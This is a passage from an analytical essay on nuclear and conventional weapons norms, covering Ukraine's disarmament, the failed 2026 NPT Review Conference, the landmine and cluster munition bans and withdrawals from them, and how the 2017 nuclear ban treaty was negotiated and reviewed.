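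Sagan explains Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons mainly by norms. In 1990, when Ukraine wanted to set itself apart from Moscow, its parliament declared by 355 votes to 4 that the country would be a non-nuclear state. Politicians who later changed their minds had to defend breaking a promise, and many argued only for keeping the weapons temporarily. Ukrainian officials also said that giving the weapons up would do more for the country's standing than keeping them.

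The other accounts explain more of Ukraine's decision to disarm than this suggests. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine was giving up an arsenal it could not readily use. The United States and its allies offered money for dismantling it and threatened economic isolation if Ukraine refused. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Norms added to these considerations by making the offer easier for Ukraine's leaders to accept.

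### Restraint in 2026

Russia broke its Budapest promise to Ukraine in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. SWP notes that some observers now consider Ukraine's decision to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory naive, and that people have raised the possibility of a Ukrainian bomb. Other governments can also conclude that written promises are unreliable.

The governments now discussing nuclear weapons are mostly umbrella states, which rejected the ban treaty and seldom complain about the unequal terms of the NPT. They are worried about Russia or China and about whether the United States would defend them, as Debs and Monteiro would predict. In Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany, government and opposition politicians have asked whether their countries might eventually need options that depend on neither Washington nor Paris.

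So far the European states in this debate have sought more protection instead of a bomb. Britain, Germany, Belgium, Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden were the first to join a French programme of nuclear consultations, joint exercises and visits by French nuclear-capable aircraft, and Norway followed in late May. France keeps sole control of its weapons. Sweden, which once planned its own bomb, has NATO's protection and a formal part in French nuclear exercises. SWP found no evidence that the European states in the debate were making technical preparations to build weapons.

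South Korea is closer to building nuclear weapons. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2022 that 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own. Their government has used this sentiment to bargain with the United States. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised closer nuclear consultation and more visible deployments, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build the bomb. Anderson and colleagues see this as the United States having to "pay more" for the same restraint. The United States has since made further concessions, allowing South Korea to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian purposes, and to build nuclear-powered submarines. This would shorten the time South Korea needed to make a warhead, though none of it involves designing one.

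Solingen and Miller explain South Korea's restraint better than norms alone do. Its government depends on exports and American troops, so it cannot ignore the consequences of building a bomb as a poll respondent can. If norms alone held the country back, such a large public majority in favour of nuclear weapons should have produced a programme by now, or at least a withdrawal from the NPT.

Iran shows what can happen to a state with a strong motive and no protector. It stayed in the NPT while enriching uranium, and many governments believed it wanted at least the option of building a bomb. The United States and Israel attacked it, and they justified the war that began in February 2026 partly as a way to stop proliferation. Their targets included declared facilities where international inspectors had found no sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material. In Debs and Monteiro's account, this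 is what usually happens to a weak state without a powerful ally. But other governments might conclude that inspections did not protect Iran, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built the bomb, has so far not been attacked. Saudi Arabia, which has kept its enrichment option open, signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in 2025.

The dispute over Iran also caused the failure of the NPT Review Conference, where members review the treaty, usually every five years. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a short draft after ten days and repeatedly cut contentious passages, but delegations kept reinserting their demands. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the final draft included a line stating that Iran "can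 never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Viet gave up on 22 May without putting the text forward.

It was the third such failure in a row. In 2015 the United States had blocked agreement over a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia had objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied. Viet called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime".

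SWP disagrees, and has the better argument. Treaty members quarrelled about disarmament and Iran, but their closing statements stressed how much they valued the treaty. Such statements are easy to make. It matters more that nearly every government still prefers a world with few nuclear powers, and that no American ally is known to have decided to build a bomb. SWP sees a greater danger in Russia and China using their arsenals to deter others from resisting their conquests while American protection becomes less reliable, because both would give frightened states a reason to leave the treaty.

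### How norms and security work together

Norms and security interests have mostly depended on each other in the history of nuclear restraint, though they are often presented as rivals. In the model from the previous section, an ally's protection lowers g, the gain from building a bomb. Inspections raise p, the chance of detection. The norm mainly raises s, the penalty, because other governments are more willing to punish a state that has broken a shared rule than one that has only acted against US wishes.

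The United States pressed Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, and the nonproliferation norm made that pressure easier to apply and less humiliating to accept. Sagan considers how the negotiations would have gone without the NPT. Ukraine would have been following the example of France and China by keeping its weapons. Western governments would have found it harder to stay united on sanctions, because each could have made its own deal with Kyiv. American money for dismantling the weapons would have looked like a foreign power buying them, whereas under the treaty Ukrainians could see it as help in keeping an international commitment.

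Power was also necessary for the norm to spread. The United States and the Soviet Union promoted the NPT because it suited them, and a treaty drafted by their weaker neighbours would probably not have stopped Park. When American leverage is weak, the norm does not always make up for it. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium in return for nuclear cooperation. It had to settle for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions.

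The norm has sometimes constrained the powerful states that created it. In January 1995 the Clinton administration wanted NPT members to extend the treaty permanently. It was also demanding that a comprehensive test ban include an automatic right to leave after ten years, which many members thought was at odds with the promise to disarm. The administration dropped that demand over the Pentagon's objections.

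Anderson and colleagues argue that this kind of legitimacy made it easier for the United States to pressure other states, and that the legitimacy is now eroding along with American power. The war on Iran may speed this up. SWP accepts that a limited strike on a military nuclear programme, as a last resort, could even strengthen the treaty, but thinks that wars of choice make aggression seem normal and so give more states a reason to want the bomb. Enforcing the norm in a way that other members consider lawless can therefore weaken it. If they stop seeing non-proliferation as a shared rule, the United States will have to use inducements or coercion to secure restraint from one country at a time, as it already partly does with South Korea.

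## Have earlier weapons bans restrained those who stayed outside them?

The landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008 are the closest precedents for banning a weapon without the states that most want to keep it. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, which makes them hold-outs, meaning states or companies that refuse a formal limit others have accepted. If a hold-out gives up the weapon anyway, stigma is one possible reason. For about thirty years the United States came close to giving up landmines, but it has abandoned much of that restraint since 2024.

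### American restraint on landmines

An anti-personnel mine can explode under someone decades after the war has ended. In the mid-1990s, UN talks on mines produced only modest limits, because every government had to agree and the heaviest users refused. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks. In October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a finished ban, and more than 120 did. Members of the treaty may never use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten.

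President Clinton was an early champion of a ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty because it wanted mines for the defence of South Korea. It still followed most of the treaty's rules. According to Amnesty International USA, it last used anti-personnel mines in 1991, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting them in 1992 and producing them in 1997. Abramson notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that the United States also led the world in paying for mine clearance.

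American use and exports stopped at least five years before the treaty existed, so the dates don't fit a simple story of a treaty restraining an outsider. The campaign for a ban began in 1992, so the same public concern could have led to both the export ban and the treaty. The treaty may still have helped sustain the restraint.

American policy later depended on who was president. In 2014 President Obama promised to stop producing and buying anti-personnel mines and to use them only in Korea. President Trump dropped those limits in January 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. President Biden restored the Korea-only rule in June 2022, as Roque (2022) reported in *US rolls back more permissive 2020 anti-personnel landmine policy*. But in late 2024 Biden agreed to give the mines to Ukraine, calling it a "limited exception". The International Campaign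 to Ban Landmines (2025) pointed out that this decision ended 32 years without exports.

In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's landmine policy. His memo (Department of War, 2025) removed all geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. But it still forbids long-lasting mines. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it if that fails. The treaty bans these mines too, so the United States has kept only the part of the norm that meets the best-known objection to mines, that they go on killing after a war. Supporters of precise nuclear weapons similarly try to meet a well-known objection to a weapon without giving the weapon up.

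It is unclear whether American forces have used anti-personnel mines since then. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites photographs suggesting that they scattered anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, but the same system can also deliver anti-personnel mines, and Human Rights Watch asked whether it had.

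### Did stigma cause the restraint?

Lack of need explains much of the American record. Just Security observed of the 2014 policy that the United States had been free to use anti-personnel mines for more than two decades and had seen no need to. It was mostly fighting weaker enemies far from home, while mines are most useful to a defender who expects to be outnumbered. Obama and Biden kept the option of using mines only in Korea, the one place where American planners expected a large ground attack.

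American military leaders still saw value in the mines, however. In 2014 the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called them "a valuable tool" and said the military was working towards a substitute. The Department of War called them a "force multiplier" when it explained the 2020 policy, and Hegseth's memo used the same phrase. Armed services rarely volunteer to give up a weapon, so these statements are weaker evidence of the mines' value than thirty years of hardly using them. Still, low military value alone does not explain why Obama and Biden gave up an option that the military wanted to keep.

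Allies are probably part of the explanation. The treaty forbids its members to help anyone else use the mines, and most of NATO had joined. An American unit that laid them during a joint operation would have caused legal trouble for its allies. A ban can therefore make a weapon harder to use for a country that hasn't joined but whose allies have.

Other countries that stayed outside the treaty have a mixed record. More than 50 countries once produced landmines. Amnesty International USA counted 41 that had stopped by about 2020, though many of those had joined the treaty. Open landmine trade had largely ended by the late 1990s. India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea still appear to produce landmines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

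Amnesty International USA also reported that only three governments, Syria, Myanmar and North Korea, had used landmines in the five years before about 2020. That count may be too low, since Ukraine says Russia has used them on its territory since 2014. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) describes the campaigners' latest annual report, which found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Ukraine belongs to the treaty, and the other four are among roughly 35 states outside it. About nine in ten outsiders therefore seem to have laid no mines in the past year. This is weak evidence of restraint, because few of them were fighting a ground war. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians.

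### Cluster munitions and the companies that make them

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode on impact and then act like landmines. Norway led a process much like Canada's, and governments adopted a ban in May 2008.

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of the treaty's 112 full members since then. Forty-two of them have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, according to Mines Action Canada. As with the NPT, the states that joined may have been the ones that already did not want the weapon.

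The Convention on Cluster Munitions has restrained countries outside it much less. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch also lists nine countries where there is evidence of production, including China, India, Russia and the NATO members Poland and Romania.

Campaigners also tried to reach the manufacturers. Some investors drew up lists of cluster munition makers they would not invest in, and the American company Textron stopped making the weapons in 2016. (Campaigners have since tried divestment against the makers of nuclear weapons.) A company may quit because investors shun it or because too few customers are buying, and its exit alone doesn't show which. A government that still wants the weapon can also look for another supplier. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but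 The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports evidence of new production there. The customer is the United States, under a three-year contract Israel signed in September 2025 to make and transfer the weapons, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026).

In July 2023 President Biden agreed to give cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions.

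Campaigners had argued that armies no longer needed cluster munitions. In *No, NATO doesn't need to return to failed cluster munitions*, Herby and Gabelnick (2024) point out that many more accurate and reliable weapons have become available since the Cold War. This is a good argument when a war is short and stockpiles are full, but in a long war the substitutes can run out, and a government that still has cluster munitions in storage will be tempted to bring them back.

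### How much the public dislikes each weapon

American public opinion did little to stop the transfers to Ukraine. It seems to have depended more on party loyalty than on views of the weapon, since a plurality of Democrats eventually backed Biden's decision and a majority of Republicans opposed it.

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) help to explain the weak reaction. In January 2023 they gave 1,046 American adults a story in which Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for one of Japan's opponents. Each participant saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), then picked one from each pair.

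The researchers varied four features at random: the country attacked, the type of weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent), and how many people the strike would kill ("some", "many" or "a massive amount of"). This design, called a conjoint experiment, can separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of the damage it usually does.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (five-point scale) |
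|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Cluster munition instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

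Making a strike nuclear reduced approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" did. Using a cluster munition reduced approval only about a quarter as much as using a nuclear weapon did. More than two-thirds of participants strongly supported a ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but less than a third strongly supported one on cluster munitions.

Participants chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time even when a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed. In the al-Qaeda experiment by Press and colleagues, about half preferred the more effective nuclear strike, but al-Qaeda, unlike China and Russia, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

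Allison and colleagues doubt that fear of retaliation explains their ranking of weapons, because participants thought a Chinese counterattack was about equally likely whatever weapon the United States used (87.1 percent for a conventional strike and 87.6 percent for a chemical one). But the researchers did not ask how severe the counterattack would be, and people could reasonably expect a nuclear strike to bring a nuclear reply. Participants may also have imagined more deaths when they read "massive" next to "nuclear" than next to "cyber".

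The experiment did not cover landmines, and it can't show whether the cluster munitions treaty changed minds in the countries that joined. It does suggest that fifteen years after the treaty, most Americans still did not put cluster munitions in the same class as poison gas. A strong aversion to nuclear weapons already exists, but the United States has kept its arsenal.

### What happened when Russia's neighbours felt threatened

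Rising fear of Russia also led some members to leave the bans. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. That month, ministers from Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, and Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. All five governments gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, and Finland and Poland by 20 February 2026.

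All five cited the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban and was using mines on a large scale. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. Overton (2026) warns in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* that the Finnish purchase could reverse decades of humanitarian progress.

Other members responded mildly. At their annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' fears, while others rejected any claim that the mines' military value could outweigh the harm. In the final report, the members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

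Members at the meeting were firmer with Ukraine, which had announced in July that it was suspending the treaty during the war. They declared that the treaty does not allow suspension. It also does not let a country leave during an armed conflict. Members defended the rules about leaving more strongly than they condemned the five states that left. It is hard to shame a country for preparing to resist an invasion, especially by an enemy that uses the same weapon.

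Russia's invasion had raised the gain from breaking the norm, and the penalty was little more than an expression of regret. But the withdrawals have not set off the reverse bandwagon that Granovetter described. By November 2026 no sixth country had left, Lebanon had joined, and the treaty still had 162 members. Norway borders Russia, like the five states that left, but has stayed in, so fear of Russia was not enough by itself to make a government leave.

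### Do nuclear weapons meet the same conditions?

Countries outside a ban have complied most when they had little use for the weapon in the wars they were fighting, could do the same job another way, and cared about allies that had joined. All three conditions held for the United States and landmines until the war in Ukraine, but none held for Russia once it had invaded. American compliance was easy to reverse because the United States kept a stock of mines and made its promises in policies that the next president could cancel.

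The use of nuclear weapons comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The United States has accurate conventional weapons for most targets, a nuclear strike would horrify its allies, and the American public dislikes the idea of one far more than it dislikes cluster munitions. But American restraint in using nuclear weapons is much older than the 2017 ban treaty, so the treaty can at most reinforce it.

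The conditions under which earlier bans restrained countries outside them do not hold for possessing nuclear weapons. A landmine in storage does very little for its owner, but governments believe that a nuclear warhead protects them every day without being launched. The United States went thirty years without laying mines, which suggested that it could manage without them. Believers in deterrence see eighty-one years without a nuclear attack as proof that the arsenal works. Conventional weapons are also a doubtful substitute for nuclear ones against a nuclear-armed enemy.

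Most of NATO had joined the landmine treaty, so American commanders had to work with governments that had banned the weapon. But the same governments rely on American nuclear protection and want the United States to keep its arsenal. If they came to oppose it, they would put more pressure on Washington than countries that do not depend on American weapons.

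## How was a ban treaty made without the nuclear-armed states?

The governments that made the 2017 ban treaty followed the landmine model by writing the prohibition first and letting the states that most wanted the weapon stay away. They had spent the previous seven years building support, an effort diplomats call the humanitarian initiative. For much of that time, they talked more about what a nuclear explosion does to people than about a treaty.

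### From a Red Cross speech to a pledge

In April 2010 ICRC president Jakob Kellenberger told diplomats in Geneva that the debate about nuclear weapons "must ultimately be about human beings", and not only about military doctrine and power politics (Kellenberger 2010, *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*). The ICRC had just studied whether it or any other agency could help the victims of a nuclear attack. It found little international capacity to help them and no realistic plan, so Kellenberger expected the aftermath of any future attack to look like Hiroshima. He found it hard to imagine a lawful use of the weapons, and he called for a binding treaty to prohibit and eliminate them.

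The ICRC's position was not new; on 5 September 1945, less than a month after Nagasaki, it had publicly wished for a ban. But the speech was well timed, because the NPT's members were about to hold their review conference in New York. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt recounts in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* that they agreed there by consensus to express "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The sentence didn't oblige anyone to act, but it was useful to campaigners because the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had accepted it.

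In May 2012, sixteen countries issued a joint statement on the humanitarian side of disarmament. Two of them, Norway and Denmark, were umbrella states. Norway then held a conference on the subject in Oslo in March 2013, Mexico held a second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria held a third in Vienna that December. Attendance rose from 127 states to 146 and then 158. The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the first two conferences, although India and Pakistan came. The United States and Britain attended the third.

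Doctors, climate scientists and relief agencies presented most of the evidence. *Stigmatize. Prohibit. Eliminate* (Peace and Health Blog, 2017), published by the doctors' group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, summarises it: no medical or relief service could respond meaningfully to a nuclear explosion, and a nuclear war could disrupt the climate enough to cause famine worldwide. Participants at the conferences also heard about accidents and close calls. *The Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (Williams, Lewis and Aghlani, 2015) described the effort as a "big tent". Governments could attend and share the concern without agreeing on a remedy.

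Austria began to narrow the coalition at the end of the Vienna conference, when it pledged to work with others to stigmatize, prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons, and to fill what it called a legal gap. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons for everyone who joined, but the NPT let five of its members keep nuclear ones. Austria made the pledge alone, but more than 120 governments eventually endorsed it as the Humanitarian Pledge.

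### From consensus to majority voting

The pledge's supporters still needed somewhere to negotiate. NPT review conferences decide by consensus, so one government can block any agreement, as the United States did in 2015. That autumn the supporters went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly set up a working group, open to all UN members, that met in Geneva in 2016.

None of the nuclear-armed states took part, but several umbrella states did. They argued for balancing the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons against the security of countries that rely on them, but most other participants rejected this. Australia, an umbrella state, insisted on a vote, and in August the group recommended that negotiations on a ban begin in 2017.

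The decision then went back to the General Assembly. Ten days before the Assembly's disarmament committee voted in October, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against negotiations rather than abstain, and to stay away if talks began. Most did both. North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and it did not attend the talks either.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
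|---|---|---|---|
| Working group recommends negotiations, August 2016 | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| UN disarmament committee, October 2016 | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| UN General Assembly, December 2016 | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| Negotiating conference adopts the treaty, 7 July 2017 | 122 | 1 | 1 |

Far fewer states voted against in the last vote because the opponents had not come. Support was about the same as in October. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the talks, voted against the treaty, and Singapore abstained.

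Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired the conference, which met for a week in March 2017 and for about three weeks in June and July. On the first day Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, protested outside the room, saying "we have to be realistic".

### Changing the subject

ICAN, which began in 2007, was the main campaign group working with these governments. Its director, Beatrice Fihn, and two researchers who worked with it, Matthew Bolton and Elizabeth Minor, explained its strategy in *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons*, published by Just Security. Its campaigners wanted people to see nuclear weapons as outdated, dangerous machines rather than symbols of status, so they moved the discussion from deterrence to the laws of war, human rights and the environment.

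The change of subject also changed who counted as an expert. Governments with arsenals and classified war plans know the most about strategic stability. A burns surgeon or a diplomat from a small Pacific state knows little about missile silos but may know a lot about treating radiation victims or living near a test site. The ICRC (2016) observed that the initiative gave states without nuclear weapons the power to bring about change, which is why they supported it and the nuclear-armed states resisted it.

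Survivors had the most authority on the new subject, but earlier international discussions had often excluded them. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima, spoke at the 2017 negotiations. So did Sue Coleman, who grew up near a British test site in South Australia and described what the tests had done to Aboriginal people. Koch and Wells's experiment, in which a vivid account of a blast reduced support for a nuclear strike, suggests that such testimony can change minds. But most of the governments listening in 2017 already wanted a ban, so the testimony probably strengthened their resolve more than it changed their positions.

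Much of the work was ordinary lobbying. Campaigners telephoned politicians, pitched stories to journalists and had breakfast with friendly officials. At the UN, they looked up which countries were due to speak next and offered them talking points. Many had already worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions and knew the diplomats. This fits Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's description of a small circle of professionals who move from one campaign to the next.

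ICAN's plan followed the three verbs in the pledge in order, so it could proceed without the nuclear-armed states. Governments without nuclear weapons can condemn them and agree to prohibit them, and need the nuclear-armed states only for the last step, elimination. Peace and Health Blog described prohibition as the "bridge" between condemnation and elimination. Once a treaty existed, the nuclear-armed states would have to disarm or be seen as outlaws.

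Campaigners had earlier favoured a nuclear weapons convention, a single treaty that would ban the weapons, set a schedule for destroying them and provide for inspections. A 2007 book co-edited by the physician Tilman Ruff, one of ICAN's founders, made the case for it. The convention would have been a much better treaty if the nuclear-armed states had been willing to negotiate it. They were not, so a campaign that waited for them could only have kept asking them to negotiate.

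### What campaigners took from scholars

ICAN's leaders had read academic work on how weapons become stigmatized, including Tannenwald's, and set out to use it. In *The Discursive Turn Arrives in Turtle Bay*, Bolton and Minor (2016) write that the campaign borrowed "self-consciously" from theories of international relations about how language shapes what governments regard as normal.

Bolton gives the fullest explanation in an article for E-International Relations, using the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Douglas argued that people call a thing dirty because it does not fit their way of classifying the world, not because it is dirty in itself, and that taboos protect the classification. Nuclear weapons do not fit the rules by which governments distinguish legitimate force from atrocity. In Bolton's account, governments accepted them anyway by promising to disarm eventually and by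 insisting that the weapons were safe in the right hands. The dread of the weapons then shifted to survivors, whom neighbours might shun as contaminated, and to "rogue" states that wanted their own.

ICAN tried to turn the dread of nuclear weapons against the states that owned them. It repeated that there were no safe hands for them, and its activists told diplomats that they had blood on their hands. The activists called the umbrella states "weasels" so often that some of those states' diplomats started using the name themselves. ICAN wanted survivors to propose policy as well as describe their suffering, and a diplomat from one umbrella state complained that the campaign was "politicizing" their testimony.

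The campaign tried to strip nuclear weapons of their mystique while making them seem uniquely evil. One activist told Bolton that the bomb should be "not a magic Other, but a really bad Other". These aims are compatible, since a weapon can be both useless and horrible. But a believer in deterrence can accept everything the doctors said in Oslo and reply that the horror is what keeps the peace. The humanitarian evidence doesn't rebut this without the further argument that deterrence will one day fail. Peace and Health Blog makes that argument with the phrase "when—not if", but the date and probability of failure are unknown.

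Scholarship probably influenced the treaty's design more than it influenced the campaign's slogans. Earlier campaigners had stigmatized landmines without drawing on Mary Douglas's work. But if a treaty can work by disgracing states that keep nuclear weapons, it can begin without inspections, and therefore without the consent of the states that would be inspected. Fihn and her colleagues say they wanted the treaty to make pariahs of those who kept the weapons more than to monitor them. The evidence for this influence comes mostly from Bolton, who contributed to all three accounts and acknowledges that he is not a neutral observer. Bolton and Minor also concede that the campaign may have made the theories less critical by adapting them for use at the UN.

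### What the treaty requires

The treaty's short text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), bans members from ever developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing or stockpiling nuclear weapons. Members also may not transfer or accept them, use or threaten to use them, or let another country station them on their territory. They may not help or encourage anyone to do any of these things.

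The treaty combines a non-use norm with a development norm, and both go further than the nuclear taboo. The taboo covers only first use, but the treaty also forbids its members to use nuclear weapons in retaliation for a nuclear attack. Its ban on threats rules out nuclear deterrence, and its bans on hosting nuclear weapons and encouraging prohibited activities are aimed at states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. These were the main new promises for most of the countries that joined, since they had already agreed under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons.

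A nuclear-armed state can join in either of two ways:

- It can destroy its weapons first. An international authority then checks that the programme has ended for good, and the state accepts inspections of its remaining nuclear material.
- It can join first. It must immediately take its weapons out of operational service, submit a plan within 60 days for destroying them, and negotiate the plan with the authority. The members must approve the result. In 2022 they set a limit of ten years for the destruction, with a possible extension.

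A country that hosts another state's nuclear weapons can also join before they are removed, but it must then have them removed promptly. The treaty does not name the authority that would verify disarmament. If a nuclear-armed state joins before the members have chosen one, the UN secretary-general must call a special meeting.

The treaty also deals with harm that nuclear weapons have already done. Each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction who suffered from their use or testing, and must help these people take part in social and economic life. It must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other members that are able to help must do so.

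These duties fall first on the country where the victims live, even if another country exploded the bomb. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its weapons, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs, have both joined the treaty. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons is also responsible for helping the countries it affected, but no state known to have done either is a member.

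### What the campaign gained and gave up

The treaty's supporters moved faster by going ahead without the nuclear-armed states, and adopted it less than a year after the working group's recommendation. They also avoided a mistake in the comprehensive test ban of 1996, which cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including several nuclear-armed states that never have. The ban treaty needed ratification by any 50 countries. Honduras became the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect 90 days later, on 22 January 2021.

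Negotiating without the nuclear-armed states also produced a clearer text. Under a consensus rule, the most reluctant government sets the terms. The 2017 conference could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds majority, and the most reluctant governments did not attend. The negotiators did not have to include an exception for retaliation, like the one many states attached to the 1925 ban on gas, and the treaty allows no reservations.

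Without the nuclear-armed states, the treaty covers none of the world's nuclear warheads and gives inspectors no access to those states. Its supporters may have given up little in practice, since the nuclear-armed states had not offered them a treaty with inspectors. Losing the support of umbrella states such as Norway and Denmark mattered more. These states had helped to start the humanitarian initiative but then voted against negotiating a ban. They had been willing to discuss the effects of nuclear weapons, and they had more influence in Washington than most of the governments that stayed.

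### Members, and the first review

By 30 November 2026 the treaty had 75 members, and another 26 states had signed it without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). These 101 states are a narrow majority of the world's countries, but fewer than the 122 that voted for the text. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, voted for it but have never signed. No NATO member has joined.

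The ban treaty had 51 members at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022, according to the ratification dates in the NPT Briefing Book. Only seven states have joined in the almost four years since. In Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, a norm should spread faster once a third of the world's states have adopted it, but the treaty's growth nearly stopped after it passed that mark in 2022.

The members held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its president was Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. On the last day the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with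 Joint Declaration* (2026), they challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and expressed alarm that governments are relying on it more. They also promised dialogue with states outside the treaty.

The ban treaty's members had much less to disagree about than the NPT's members, so they looked better by comparison when the NPT's members failed to agree on anything in May. The United States and Iran, whose quarrel caused the NPT conference to fail, do not belong to the ban treaty.

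ICAN's director, Melissa Parke (2026), reported in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* that more countries took part in the treaty's first review conference than in any earlier meeting of its members, and that they agreed on a plan to recruit others. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, by the blogger Avi Perera (2026), adds that the conference made the treaty's 15-member scientific advisory group permanent.

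Money for victims was the hardest subject. The members set up a voluntary mechanism for international help but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it over the longer term. Perera reports that a committee will keep working on the fund. Helping victims has far more support than banning nuclear weapons. In autumn 2025, a UN committee voted 170 to 4, with 5 abstentions, to hold a meeting on helping victims, according to another chapter of the NPT Briefing Book (2026). Many of those 170 governments reject the ban treaty, and some are much richer than its members. If they were willing to contribute, a fund could raise more money than it could from the treaty's members alone.

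## Has the ban treaty changed anything in states that reject it?

The ban treaty's supporters expected it to influence nuclear-armed states through stigma, not to make them disarm just because other countries had outlawed their weapons. In their view, the treaty would strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, which would stigmatize the states that own them. The stigma would start a debate inside those states and their allies, and this would eventually change policy. The political scientists Tom Sauer and Mathias Reveraert examined this theory in 2018 in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty*.

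The treaty can change policy in this way only if all four steps happen. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of a policy change would be one in sixteen. Nobody knows the real chances. So far there is some evidence for the early steps and almost none for the last.

### Has the treaty strengthened the norm?

The treaty's 75 members had all renounced nuclear weapons before they joined. *Why do states commit to the Treaty* (Mathy, 2023) examined all 197 states that could join. At that point 68 had ratified the treaty, 27 had only signed it, 40 had only voted for it, and 62 had done nothing. Mathy sorted the states into 14 regional groups and measured the pressure on each state by the share of other states in its group that had signed or joined before the treaty took effect. Jamaica, for example, was under strong pressure because nine of the 12 other countries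 in its group had done so.

Regional pressure made states significantly more likely to ratify, but it worked reliably only on those that were neither nuclear-armed nor umbrella states and already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a region whose governments have agreed by treaty to keep the weapons out. Of the 83 such states under strong pressure, 70 had signed or ratified. Kazakhstan was the only one of the 44 nuclear-armed and umbrella states that had ratified. Countries in the same region also tend to have similar interests, so some of what looks like pressure may be governments reaching the same conclusion separately.

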